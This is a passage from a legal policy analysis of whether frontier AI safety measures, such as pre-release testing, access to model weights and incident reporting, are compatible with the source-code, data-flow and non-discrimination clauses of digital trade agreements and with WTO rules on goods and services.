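The way governments write these clauses has favoured the industry's view. In the UK, according to Jones, Collins and colleagues, companies had regular input through a trade advisory group on telecoms and technology, which has since been disbanded, while consumer groups, unions and researchers had no equivalent. EDRi reports that a House of Lords committee has called for a comprehensive review of source-code clauses, particularly their exceptions.

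How much oversight the clauses prevent depends on what auditors need. Jones, Collins and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In black-box testing, auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers training methods, documentation, internal test results and code. More access allows a more thorough audit, and a superficial audit can give people false confidence in a system. But the clauses clearly restrict access only to the code. Everything else is either unrestricted or open to dispute.

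### Deleting the clause

The Oxford brief offers the British government two options and prefers the first, which is to stop including source-code clauses in trade agreements and rely on trade secrets law. Many agreements already have an article on trade secrets, based on the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). The brief would adapt that article to cover source code obtained, disclosed or used in a way "contrary to honest commercial practices", and would expressly leave room for regulators.

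All five test measures would be compatible with such an article. A safety inspector who reads code under a published law and keeps it confidential is not acting dishonestly, nor is an evaluator who tests weights in a secure facility. Companies would still have a remedy against a competitor that stole their code.

They would lose protection in the case that originally worried them, where the government demands the code and misuses it. Trade secrets law relies on the courts of the country concerned, as the brief acknowledges. TRIPS requires governments to protect undisclosed test data that companies submit to get certain medicines and farm chemicals approved, but it has no similar rule for software. Drafters could fill this gap with a rule that lets a government require source code or weights for a safety check, but obliges it to protect them from disclosure and prevent their commercial use.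 Companies would probably still prefer a ban, because leaks are hard to prove and can't be undone.

### Rewriting the exceptions

The second option is to keep the clause but reword it. Some of the proposed changes would help with frontier models, while others address different problems.

A definition of "source code" would help most. The brief reports that computer scientists have no settled definition, and warns that a tribunal might extend the term to algorithms, training data and machine-learning models. Including training data seems far-fetched, since data are not instructions, but a sentence excluding data and weights would remove the doubt without disadvantaging regulators. It would disadvantage developers, though, and they would surely ask for data and weights to be included instead. A government that opens negotiations on the definition could end up with a broader one than it started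 with.

The brief also recommends that the definition exclude application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send requests to one another. The exclusion responds to a stricter reading of the clause than most. Irion argued in a 2021 study that even black-box audits through an AI system's interfaces violate the clause, which would put pre-release testing at risk. The argument is that an API consists of code, so a demand for access to an API is a demand for access to code. But paying customers send prompts through APIs every day, and developers don't regard them as having seen the source code. The exclusion is worth having mainly because it is easy to add and would prevent this argument from being raised.

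The UK's recent clauses give "designated conformity assessment bodies" access to source code without defining the term, and the brief also suggests covering any assessment "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. This would solve a problem under USMCA, where a developer could object to a private laboratory reading its code. Governments often lack the staff to examine a frontier model themselves, so they are likely to need such laboratories.

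The brief would go further by also allowing laws that open code to workers' representatives, consumer organisations and independent researchers, as well as disclosure in arbitration and mediation. These proposals make sense for software that ranks employees or removes people's posts, because the people affected need an explanation. They matter little for the five test measures, which all rely on public authorities or evaluators those authorities have chosen. They would also be the hardest to negotiate, because each additional reader of the code increases the risk of a leak.

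Finally, the brief proposes a broad exemption for AI regulation, modelled on the privacy exemption in the EU–New Zealand agreement. That exemption lets each party adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, and nothing in the agreement affects that protection. A similar sentence on AI would permit all five measures and would not need updating as the technology changed. But it would leave the source-code clause with very little effect on AI, because a government that wanted a rival's code could call its demand AI regulation. A partner would therefore be unlikely to accept the exemption unless it cared little about the clause, in which case the parties could delete the clause instead.

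The EU–Singapore wording already achieves much of what the second option aims for. A government that can't get the clause deleted could reasonably ask for that text plus a definition of source code that excludes model weights. Better wording in a new agreement would not make existing agreements less strict, so the brief urges the UK to seek changes to the CPTPP clause through that agreement's review. Canada would have to do the same with USMCA before it could routinely inspect American code.

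## Testing a duty against rules on data flows, authorisation and discrimination

A safety law that does not require access to source code can still breach a digital trade agreement. Many modern agreements limit a government's power to require that data stay in the country or to block its transfer abroad. The EU–Singapore agreement also restricts governments' licensing of online services, and USMCA forbids discrimination against foreign digital products. As in the analysis of the source-code clauses, suppose Canada imposes the five test measures on an American developer and Singapore imposes them on a European one.

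### Testing weights inside the country

Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data, or the servers that process it, inside the country. It appeals to governments partly because their inspectors can easily reach a local server. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, lists enforcement and auditing among the aims of domestic data rules.

Article 19.12 of USMCA bans localisation. Under the text from the International Trade Administration, a country cannot require a "covered person" to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. An American company that supplies services in Canada is a covered person.

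The access-to-weights measure comes close to a banned requirement to use or locate computing facilities in Canada, because the developer must provide its weights for testing in a secure facility there. Whether it breaches the ban depends mostly on who runs the servers. If the Canadian government owns or rents them, the developer hands over a copy of the weights and keeps serving its Canadian customers from Virginia, so it neither uses nor locates a computing facility in Canada. If Canada instead orders the developer to install its own server in Ottawa and give the testers access, the order matches the ban almost word for word.

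In the second case, Canada could still argue that the server is not a computing facility under USMCA. The agreement defines a computing facility as a server or storage device for processing or storing information "for commercial use", and a server that only runs safety tests has no customers. The developer would reply that passing the test is a step towards selling the model. A government that supplies the hardware itself avoids this dispute.

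USMCA's digital trade chapter also does not apply to information that a government, or someone acting for it, holds or processes, or to measures on collecting that information. A copy of the weights in a government laboratory, or in a private laboratory testing on the government's behalf, fits this description. But Canada shouldn't rely on this exclusion too heavily, because a panel would probably look for a narrower reading. Any source code that a regulator obtained would also become government-held information, so a broad reading would permit the demands that Article 19.16 forbids.

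The EU–Singapore agreement has a similar carve-out. A footnote in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union extends it to the "systems, infrastructure or facilities" used for the information, wording that fits a government test centre well. Article 5 is also narrower than the American rule, because it bans only measures that restrict data transfers in one of five listed ways. These include requiring companies to process data on local computing facilities or to keep it in the country. A European developer that sends one copy of its model to Singapore can still store and run the model in Paris, so Singapore does not appear to have restricted any transfer, though the developer could object that Singapore is insisting on local processing.

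Requiring access to weights therefore complies with both agreements if the government supplies the facility. If the developer has to supply it, the requirement probably breaches USMCA, and Canada would find the breach hard to justify. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) points out that Article 19.12, unlike the article on data flows, has no public-policy exception of its own. Inspecting source code in a government reading room would also comply with Article 19.12, but it would still breach the source-code clause.

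A government without suitable computers could test remotely. When the European Commission requests access to a model under its 2026 regulation, it can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given time). Evaluators could then run demanding tests on the developer's servers, wherever those are.

USMCA's financial services chapter offers a useful compromise between local and remote access. Governments may not require local servers as long as regulators have access to the information, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The USMCA impact on the financial services sector*. Global Affairs Canada's *Financial services chapter summary* describes this access as "immediate, direct, complete and ongoing". The rule covers only financial institutions and cross-border suppliers of financial services, but a similar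 one could work for AI. Under such a rule, Canada could demand local testing only if a developer refused to give evaluators adequate remote access.

Even a clear breach may go unchallenged. The Wilson Center's *USMCA data and digital trade provisions status check* describes a Mexican proposal to keep payment data in the country as a violation of USMCA, but says the Trump administration reportedly did not dispute Mexico's rationale.

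### Blocking an untested model

Pre-release testing achieves little unless Canada can keep an untested model off its market. Fines may work against a company with Canadian offices, but a developer that serves Canadians entirely from Virginia could ignore the fines. Canada might then order internet providers to block the service.

Under Article 19.11 of USMCA, no government may "prohibit or restrict" cross-border transfers of information that a covered person makes for its business. Prompts sent to Virginia and the answers sent back are such transfers, so a network block is a prohibition.

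A ban on offering the model, backed by fines, is harder to classify. Canada would argue that it is regulating a service rather than data. But Rangel and colleagues, who oppose these rules, say trade tribunals have read "restriction" to mean anything with a limiting effect, and cite a WTO ruling on China's raw-material exports. On that reading, the ban is a restriction because it stops the flow of prompts and answers. Rangel and colleagues also warn that a foreign company could use the article against an order to delete a model trained on improperly obtained data, such as the one the US Federal Trade Commission gave a photo-storage business in 2021. A company could challenge an order to withdraw an untested model in the same way.

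The WTO case is an imperfect precedent because it concerned limits on exporting physical goods. Under the broad reading, a ban on any online service, even a fraudulent pharmacy, would count as a data restriction, because every online service consists of data transfers. A panel might hesitate to go that far, but Canada should prepare to defend its ban under the article's exception for measures necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective. Leblond and Camilleri (2025), in *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement*, warn that panels could read such exceptions narrowly or broadly.

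Under a footnote to Article 19.11, a law loses the exception if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and so puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Canada would lose the exception if it required tests only for models hosted abroad. Applying the same rule to models hosted in Toronto and Virginia would avoid this problem.

The CPTPP may give governments more room to set conditions, since its members promise only to "allow" transfers. Rangel and colleagues think the same verb permits conditions in an agreement of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. By that reasoning, Canada could more easily defend a testing condition imposed on a Japanese developer than one imposed on an American developer.

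The fifth restriction banned by the EU–Singapore agreement's data-flow article is "prohibiting the transfer of data into the territory of the Party". If Singapore blocked a French model's answers at the network level, it would be imposing this restriction and would need the article's exception, which can cover AI safety. The EU–New Zealand agreement bans the other four restrictions but not this one, so the same block would probably not breach its data-flow article. A fine for selling an untested model doesn't clearly match any of the five restrictions.

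The testing itself complies with both agreements because the evaluator's queries don't restrict data transfers. Enforcement is safest if the law penalises developers first and reserves network blocks for those that ignore the penalties.

### Incident reports and data that must stay at home

Filing an incident report can involve sending data across a border, which data-flow rules are meant to encourage, but another country's law may stop the developer from sending it. About three-quarters of countries place some conditions on sending data abroad, according to figures that Rangel and colleagues cite.

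Suppose a French developer has 15 days to report an incident to Singapore, and the best evidence is a set of chat logs from users in Lyon. Under EU law, personal data can flow freely only to places whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other destinations, the developer needs a safeguard such as standard contractual clauses. As of 2025, the Commission had not judged Singapore adequate. Its decision on Canada applied only to commercial organisations, so it would not cover a report to a Canadian regulator.

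The trade agreement doesn't resolve this conflict. Article 6 of the EU–Singapore agreement lets each side keep the rules on personal data that "it deems appropriate", provided its law offers generally available ways to transfer data with protection. The EU may therefore restrict the transfer of the logs, and Singapore may demand the report. The developer has to satisfy both, which should usually be possible because a regulator seldom needs users' names to understand how a filter failed. Singapore could help by accepting redacted reports and making a separate legal request for the logs when it needs them.

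Incident reporting therefore passes under both agreements. But if Canada also required developers to keep their logs on a Canadian server, ready for an investigation, it would breach Article 19.12 of USMCA, which bans compulsory local storage of commercial records. Canada could instead require developers to preserve the logs wherever they normally keep them and to supply copies on request.

### Licences for dangerous services and for online ones

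Article 8 of the EU–Singapore agreement bars both sides from requiring prior authorisation "solely on the ground that a service is provided online", or imposing anything with an equivalent effect. For example, a travel agent that can open a shop without a licence shouldn't need one to open a website. USMCA's digital trade chapter has no such article.

Pre-release testing might count as authorisation. The developer doesn't need a permit, but it has to give an evaluator access and then wait 30 days. If Singapore could also forbid the release after a bad result, the test would in effect be a licence.

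Even so, the measure complies with Article 8, because compliance depends on the reason for the requirement. Singapore would require the test because a frontier model might, for example, help someone make a weapon. A footnote confirms that governments may require authorisation for online services on "other policy grounds", and it doesn't require Singapore to show that the test is necessary.

Drafters can check a law by asking whether the duty would still apply if the developer delivered the model on a hard drive. If the law covered hosted chatbots but exempted the same model on a customer's own computers, the EU could argue that Singapore's real objection was to the service being online. Singapore could answer that hosted chatbots reach more people, and the word "solely" would help its case. Covering both kinds of delivery avoids the dispute. A rule requiring every AI website to register,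 however harmless its model, would be much harder to defend.

### A threshold that catches only foreign developers

Article 19.4 of USMCA forbids governments from treating a digital product from a partner country less favourably than "other like digital products". Before applying this rule to AI, a lawyer has to decide whether a hosted model is a digital product.

The definition of a digital product covers computer programs, text, images and other digitally encoded products that are made for commercial sale or distribution and can be transmitted electronically. Model weights that customers buy and download fit easily. A hosted model is less certain, because customers pay for access without receiving the model, so it looks like a service. But the definition requires only that a product *can* be transmitted, and a developer can move its model between data centres. The text and images that the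 developer sells as the model's answers may also be digital products, even if the model isn't. A footnote leaves open whether digital products are goods or services, so a model could be a service and still meet the definition. A cautious government should assume that the article applies.

Suppose that Canada copies SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Twelve American developers each offer one model in Canada, and five of them exceed both thresholds. None of Canada's four developers does. The law's text doesn't refer to nationality, but all five companies that have to comply are American.

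The result could depend on whether the agreement uses the singular or the plural. *Non-Discrimination Provisions in Digital Trade Chapters/Agreements* (2021), a post on a trade law blog, points out that USMCA protects "a digital product", while the CPTPP and DEPA protect "digital products". The singular suggests that the United States could pick one American model that needs testing and compare it with one Canadian model that doesn't, whereas the plural suggests comparing all the foreign products with all the domestic ones. The post illustrates the difference with ten search engines, half of them foreign, and a law that burdens one from each country. The table applies both methods to that example and to AI developers, assuming that all the products are alike.

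| Products that the law burdens | Comparing one product with another | Comparing the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 foreign and 1 of 5 domestic search engines | Foreign product treated worse | Equal treatment |
| 5 of 12 foreign and 0 of 4 domestic AI models | Foreign product treated worse | Foreign group treated worse (42% against 0%) |
| 5 of 12 foreign and 2 of 4 domestic AI models | Foreign product treated worse | Foreign group treated no worse (42% against 50%) |

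The post calls the one-to-one method a mistake and notes that WTO tribunals have repeatedly rejected it, so a USMCA panel might not adopt it. The singular also replaced the plural late, between the USMCA text published on 30 September 2018 and the version signed two months later, after lawyers had tidied the wording. But Canada's law is vulnerable to challenge under either method, because it burdens no Canadian developer.

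Canada's best defence is that models above and below the thresholds are not "like" products, since only the larger ones have dangerous abilities. This supports the compute threshold, although more efficient training has weakened the link between computation and capability. It doesn't support the revenue threshold, because a developer's revenue doesn't affect how dangerous its model is. Canada could say that small companies can't afford to comply, but that would justify exempting them without showing that their models are different. CCIA already complains that foreign platform laws target American companies "through carefully calibrated thresholds". It speaks for the industry, but its complaint would be persuasive if Canada had set the revenue threshold just above the revenue of the largest Canadian developer.

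Canada could lose even if it had no AI developers of its own. Under another footnote, products from countries outside USMCA also count as "other like digital products". If a Chinese laboratory trained an equally capable model with less computation and was not covered by the law, an American developer could use that model as its comparison.

This risk affects all five measures, including the published safety framework, which complies easily with the other rules discussed here. Article 19.4 has no public-policy exception of its own. Canada could reduce the risk by basing the threshold on what models can do and dropping the revenue test.

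The EU–Singapore agreement has no equivalent article. *Non-Discriminatory Treatment of Digital Trade Products in the EU-NZ FTA* (2022), by the same blogger, found none in the EU–New Zealand agreement or three recent British agreements. Negotiators apparently thought that other provisions already covered discrimination. The EU would have to challenge a Singaporean threshold under the services rules in its free trade agreement with Singapore or under WTO law.

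The United States has put a looser promise into its newer deals. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) compares nine, in which the partner agrees to refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital products. Eight also cover digital services, so they apply to a hosted model whether it counts as a product or a service. The deals don't define "discriminate". Their articles on digital services taxes ban discrimination "in law or in fact", but the articles on digital trade omit those words. Malaysia could therefore argue that a threshold that never mentions nationality is allowed, even if only American developers meet it. It could also cite a footnote, found only in its deal, on its right to regulate in the public interest. Washington would reply that the ordinary meaning of "discriminate" includes discrimination in practice.

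## Testing a duty against WTO rules on goods and services

A country that has signed no digital trade agreement must still fit an AI safety law within the rules of the World Trade Organization, which bind all 166 of its members. For goods, the main texts are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers product rules and testing. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. None of them mentions AI. The same safety test can comply with the rules for goods and breach those for services, or the reverse, so a lawyer first has to decide whether a frontier model is a good or a service.

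### A good, a service or both

A robot shipped across a border is a good, and the model that steers it is part of that good. Customs officers can charge a tariff on it. When someone in Toronto puts questions to a model in Virginia, only answers cross the border, so the developer is supplying a service. Delivery over the internet makes no difference, because WTO panels have treated GATS as technologically neutral since a dispute over online gambling (Lachmann 2025, *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*).

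Weights that a customer downloads and runs on its own computers are harder to classify, and WTO members have never settled whether such electronic deliveries are goods or services. If the weights were shipped on a hard drive, they would arrive as part of a good, and the customer would end up with the same working copy, which suggests that the method of delivery shouldn't matter. But tariff schedules list physical things, and the EU has long held that electronic deliveries are services.

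WTO members have a similar disagreement about the organization's old ban on customs duties on "electronic transmissions". According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the United States argues that the term includes the content of a transmission, such as a film or a program, while India argues that it doesn't. Even if India accepted the US reading, members would have agreed only to charge no customs duties on downloads, which would leave open whether a download is a good.

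Some of the difficulty would remain even if members agreed on a label. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, points out that AI has features of both goods and services and keeps changing, whereas the drafters of the TBT Agreement had in mind tangible products that stay the same after testing.

The label changes a good deal:

| What a government must do | If the model is part of a good | If the model is a service |
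|---|---|---|
| Treat all foreign countries alike | Yes | Yes, apart from exemptions it has listed |
| Treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike | Yes, for every product | Only in sectors where it has made a commitment |
| Keep the duty no more restrictive than necessary | Yes | Only to a limited extent, and only in those sectors |
| Start from international standards | Yes, unless they would not work | No general duty |
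| Show other members the draft | Yes, if it may significantly affect trade and departs from international standards | No general duty, but it must publish the law by the time it takes effect |

Governments accused of breaking the goods rules used to argue that their measures belonged under the services agreement, GATS. South Korea made this argument about a standard for mobile internet software, which it said concerned a technical interface rather than a product. China argued similarly about its rules on storing data within the country. Lachmann finds that governments have stopped raising this objection in recent years, even over AI. This change reflects how members now behave, not a ruling, and a government facing a formal complaint might well revive the argument.

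A law can also fall under both the goods rules and the services rules, as WTO judges held in 1997 in a dispute over bananas. A statute that covers every frontier model, however the developer delivers it, would have to satisfy both.

### Product rules for machines that contain AI

The TBT Agreement covers technical regulations (mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods) and conformity assessment. A rule that a household robot must refuse to help its owner make a nerve agent is a technical regulation, and testing whether the robot refuses is conformity assessment. A duty to let an evaluator test the robot, with no requirement that it pass, fits neither category well. It might fall outside parts of the agreement, but the GATT's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

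Article 2.1 requires a country to treat imports as well as it treats like products from home or from any other country. The United States lost a case under this article in 2012. It had banned clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, because their flavour attracted young smokers, but it had not banned menthol cigarettes, nearly all of which were American. The judges asked whether the law hurt imports in practice and, if so, whether the harm came only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The law failed the second test because menthol attracts young smokers too. A Canadian AI law that exempted an equally dangerous class of robots, mostly made in Canada, would fail for the same reason.

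Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of doing nothing. The article lists human safety and national security among these objectives. When India argued that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security, the United States pointed to that list. A government therefore can't escape Article 2.2 by calling its AI law a security measure, although a separate exception may help it.

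In practice, the complaining country has to suggest a less restrictive measure that would work as well. For AI safety it might propose a 14-day test instead of a 30-day one, or a report from an approved private laboratory. The importing country can answer that a shorter test finds fewer dangerous abilities, but it will need evidence.

Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU lost a case on this point in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for others if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific".

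*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) reports that by August 2024 the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main standards bodies, had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside bodies can certify compliance. But a well-run company can still build a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A regulator could therefore base a rule on safety management on the standard and still fairly argue that it does not replace testing the model.

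Under Article 2.5, a technical regulation that serves a listed objective and matches a relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this. Azevedo notes that the presumption doesn't extend to conformity assessment. A country that wants to export its testing duty therefore has a reason to get the requirements behind the test into an international standard first.

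Article 2.9 requires a government to notify the WTO of a draft rule that may significantly affect trade if no relevant standard exists or the draft departs from one. The government must do this while it can still change the text, allow reasonable time for comments (members recommend at least 60 days), and take the comments into account. In an emergency, it can notify the WTO after adopting the rule.

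Under Articles 5 and 6, foreign suppliers must have access to testing on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers get, and a procedure may not be stricter than the importing country needs for adequate confidence in the product. Officials may ask only for the information they need and must protect commercial secrets. If a supplier modifies an approved product, officials may check only what is necessary to be confident that it still complies. This last rule matters a lot for AI because a developer may update a robot's model every week.

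Article 6 also requires governments to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even when the procedures differ from their own, if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. This is firmer than the best-endeavour clauses in the EU–Singapore agreement, but the importing government still decides whether the assurance is equivalent.

### How WTO members discussed the EU's AI Act

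The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members. Members can use the committee to raise a "specific trade concern" about another government's rule, often before the rule becomes law. Lachmann reports that China did so, initially making eight points. One was that the EU should change the draft's definition of an AI system because it was too broad. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

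China later shortened its list and dropped the request for a new definition. The EU changed the wording before it adopted the Act, but the definition stayed broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained the law to others in its replies but adopted little of their input.

Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, is more hopeful and calls the committee a unique forum where governments can examine each other's AI rules at an early stage. Both views can be right, because a discussion can clear up misunderstandings without changing a law on which a government has staked its reputation. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about the intangible side of digital products up to summer 2025, including 25 raised since 2020. None of the 47 had become a formal dispute by the end of 2025, and all but one involved China, the EU or the United States.

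A smaller country planning a testing duty should still notify it. Notifying takes very little effort, and the comments would show which partners object and why. The country need not concede that the TBT Agreement applies, since China once described one of its notifications as a gesture of good will.

### Services and the commitments of the 1990s

Two GATS duties apply to nearly every service. Article II requires most-favoured-nation treatment, so Canada may not treat an American chatbot worse than a like chatbot from Japan. Article III requires governments to publish their rules.

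The duties on market access and national treatment depend on each member's schedule, which lists the sectors it has opened and the conditions it has attached. Most schedules date from the 1990s, before frontier models existed, but old wording can cover new services. In the gambling dispute, WTO judges found that the United States had opened its market to online betting through an entry for "other recreational services", although American officials insisted they had never meant to do so. A hosted model probably belongs under computer services, perhaps as data processing, though a model that gives medical or legal advice might fall under another heading.

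Article XVI forbids a country that has made a full market-access commitment to impose certain limits, such as a quota on the number of suppliers. The same judges held that banning a service outright amounts to a quota of zero. A testing duty is different because any developer that goes through the test can sell. Rules that ban a type of AI are more open to challenge. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the AI Act's list of prohibited systems could conflict with both agreements.

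A badly drawn threshold could breach the national treatment rule in Article XVII of GATS. Suppose again that a Canadian law covers five of twelve American developers and none of Canada's four. If the law worsens the position of like foreign suppliers, it breaches Article XVII even if Canada had a good reason for the threshold. In a 2016 case about Argentina's financial rules, WTO judges held that GATS has no counterpart to the "legitimate regulatory distinction" in the cigarette case. Canada would have to argue that the models are not alike or rely on an exception. If the models were parts of robots, Canada could defend the threshold as a legitimate regulatory distinction under Article 2.1.

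GATS has a weaker necessity requirement than the TBT Agreement. Article VI requires governments to apply their rules reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors they have opened. It also contains a limited necessity test for licensing requirements and technical standards. Under that test, a complainant must show, among other things, that the rule undermines a commitment and that nobody could reasonably have expected the rule when the country made that commitment. Hardly anyone in 1994 expected a government to test chatbots for knowledge of bioweapons, so the second condition is unusually easy to meet for AI.

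About 70 members, including the United States, the EU and China, have since agreed on more detailed disciplines for licensing services. They finished the text in December 2021, and each participant writes it into its own GATS schedule, so suppliers from every WTO member benefit. Regulators must base their requirements on objective and transparent criteria, charge reasonable fees, decide independently of the companies they regulate and, as far as practicable, tell applicants roughly how long a decision will take. The text has no general necessity test. If a government can block a model's release after a bad result, it should assume that these disciplines apply. A 30-day test with published criteria would comfortably meet them, unlike one that let the evaluator postpone its answer indefinitely.

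### Whose test results count

A government that accepts test reports from some countries but not others may breach its most-favoured-nation obligation, depending on why it treats them differently.

Suppose Canada accepts safety reports from a laboratory in Singapore but not from one in Brazil. The refusal is lawful if Canadian officials have examined both laboratories and found that the Brazilian one can't test for cyberattack skills. But Brazil has a strong case if the two are equally competent and Canada refuses the Brazilian report only because Brazil has no digital agreement with Canada.

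Article VII of GATS expressly allows a government to recognise licences or "requirements met" in a particular country, by agreement or on its own initiative. The government must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their own tests deserve recognition. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. A complainant could object that the article doesn't apply, because it refers to authorising service *suppliers* and a safety test approves a model. But permission to offer a tested model is in effect permission for its developer to supply a service, and a panel would probably accept that.

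For goods, the TBT Agreement encourages governments to conclude mutual recognition agreements and to admit foreign testing bodies on equal terms. It does not separately permit them to favour their partners in those agreements, so the safest course is to accept a report from any laboratory that meets published criteria.

It also helps to separate the laboratory's location from the developer's nationality. If Canada accepts reports from Singaporean laboratories on any company's model, an American or Brazilian developer can have its model tested there. A clause that accepts those reports only for Singaporean developers' models would be much harder to defend.

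A trade agreement can exempt governments from most-favoured-nation treatment, but only if it is broad. Article XXIV of the GATT exempts free-trade areas that remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" in goods between the parties. Article V of the GATS requires an agreement to have substantial coverage of service sectors and to remove substantially all discrimination within them. An agreement like DEPA, with rules on electronic invoices, spam and data, opens few sectors and removes few barriers, so on its own it would probably fail both tests.

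That matters little for most clauses in these agreements, because they give partners no privilege. A promise to require incident reports from every developer treats all countries alike and needs no exemption. A promise not to challenge a partner's testing law needs none either, although it binds only the government that makes it. If the EU agreed not to challenge Canada's law, the United States could still challenge it at the WTO.

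Mutual recognition is the clause most likely to need an exception from WTO rules. One solution is to put it in a full free trade agreement. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and the UK, for example, are formally amendments to such agreements. This works better for services than for goods, because Article XXIV of the GATT excuses breaches of the GATT itself, but it is uncertain whether it also excuses breaches of the TBT Agreement.

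### The new Agreement on Electronic Commerce

On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé (MC14), 66 members adopted interim arrangements for putting an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect. They account for about 70% of world trade, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The group includes China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Singapore, but not India, Brazil or the United States.

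The United States had pressed for these talks in 2017. Kanth (2026) reports in *MC14*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that the United States stayed out partly because of the exceptions for security and personal data.

The text attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) has no rules on source code, cross-border data flows or the location of servers, all of which the United States stopped supporting in 2023. It therefore avoids the obstacles that USMCA creates for an AI safety law, but it also creates no AI safety duty. The preamble mentions the "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies", which is closer to regulating developers than DEPA's wording on safe use, but a preamble imposes no obligations. Under Article 14, each party shall endeavour to have measures that aim to ensure the safety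 of goods "and, where applicable, services". That goes slightly further than the EU–Singapore agreement, whose matching provision covers only goods, but it still protects only consumers and requires only an effort.

The parties may negotiate on any new issue and must review the agreement within two years of its entry into force, when they could add an AI article. The committee would have to adopt the article by consensus. It would then take effect once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, and would bind only the parties that accept it. Such an article could reach Chinese developers through their own government, but it would not change American law.

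The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 others would be enough. Switzerland is consulting the public until 28 January 2027, according to a government notice reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, which puts the number of participants at 67.

The e-commerce agreement's standing at the WTO remains in dispute. Adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires the consensus of all members, which its supporters have failed to get. In July 2026 the United States told other members that it is "not a WTO agreement", and India asked on what institutional basis it would operate, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that on 5 and 6 October the United States criticised the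 WTO's director-general for agreeing to receive the acceptances, and the EU defended her. The participants can still bind themselves, since states can conclude a treaty without the WTO's permission.

The ban on customs duties, which members had renewed repeatedly since 1998, lapsed at the same conference. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, most members supported a draft five-year extension, but Brazil and Turkey opposed it. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the October meeting took no decision on the lapsed ban either.

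A government that has made no promise elsewhere may therefore tax downloads, including downloads of model weights. Elms (2026), in *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, doubts that any customs office could collect the money. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* points out that the lapse did not itself impose any tariff. The 66 participants will not be allowed to tax each other's transmissions once their agreement is in force. A tariff would not help a government determine whether a model is safe, so the lapse has little bearing on the five test measures.

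### One test for a chatbot and a robot

Suppose an American developer wants to sell a new model in Canada both as an online service run from servers in Virginia and as part of a household robot built in Ohio. Canada requires 30 days of query access before either release, and may refuse the release if the model gives serious help with biological weapons. Assume Canada has made a full GATS commitment covering the online model.

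In the online version, the duty applies to every developer above a threshold, so on its face it treats countries alike. It sets no quota, because any number of models can pass. That could change if Canada funded an evaluator that could test only ten models a year and let the queue grow. A developer would call this a disguised quota. Article XVI is mainly about limits written into the law, but the delay would also be hard to defend as reasonable administration under Article VI. The test complies if there are enough staff and the criteria are published.

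The threshold is the part of the duty most open to challenge, as it was under USMCA's rule on digital products. Evidence that only models above the threshold give useful help with weapons would probably be enough to show that smaller models are not "like" them, but a threshold based on revenue would again be hard to defend.

The duty must meet more WTO requirements when it applies to the robot. The ban on help with weapons is a technical regulation and the 30-day procedure is a conformity assessment, so Canada should notify other WTO members of the draft and answer their comments. It must also consider the relevant standards, though none is likely to replace the weapons test, and justify the procedure's length and strictness. Thirty days for a new model seems defensible, given the harm a failure could cause.

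Testing the same model twice is much harder to justify. If the online version passed in March, Canada would learn almost nothing new from a second weapons test for the robot in April. The necessity rules would push Canada to reuse the first report and test only what the robot adds, such as whether it can handle laboratory equipment or hurt someone with its arms. If the developer then updated the model to improve its French, Canada could run a short check that the safeguards still worked, but probably could not start another 30-day period.

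For the robot, Article 6 would also require Canada to consider equivalent reports from abroad whenever possible. For the online model, Canada could refuse all foreign reports without breaching Article VII, but once it accepted some, it would have to give other countries a chance to qualify.

Pre-release testing therefore complies with WTO rules for both the online model and the robot if Canada sets the threshold by danger and avoids needless repetition. Canada is more exposed to a claim of discrimination when it tests the online model, and to a claim that the test is excessive when it tests the robot. Many robots will also use a larger model over the internet, in which case both sets of rules apply to one purchase. A single law would cover all of these cases if it followed the product rules on necessity and notification and set a threshold strict enough for GATS.

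### The other four measures

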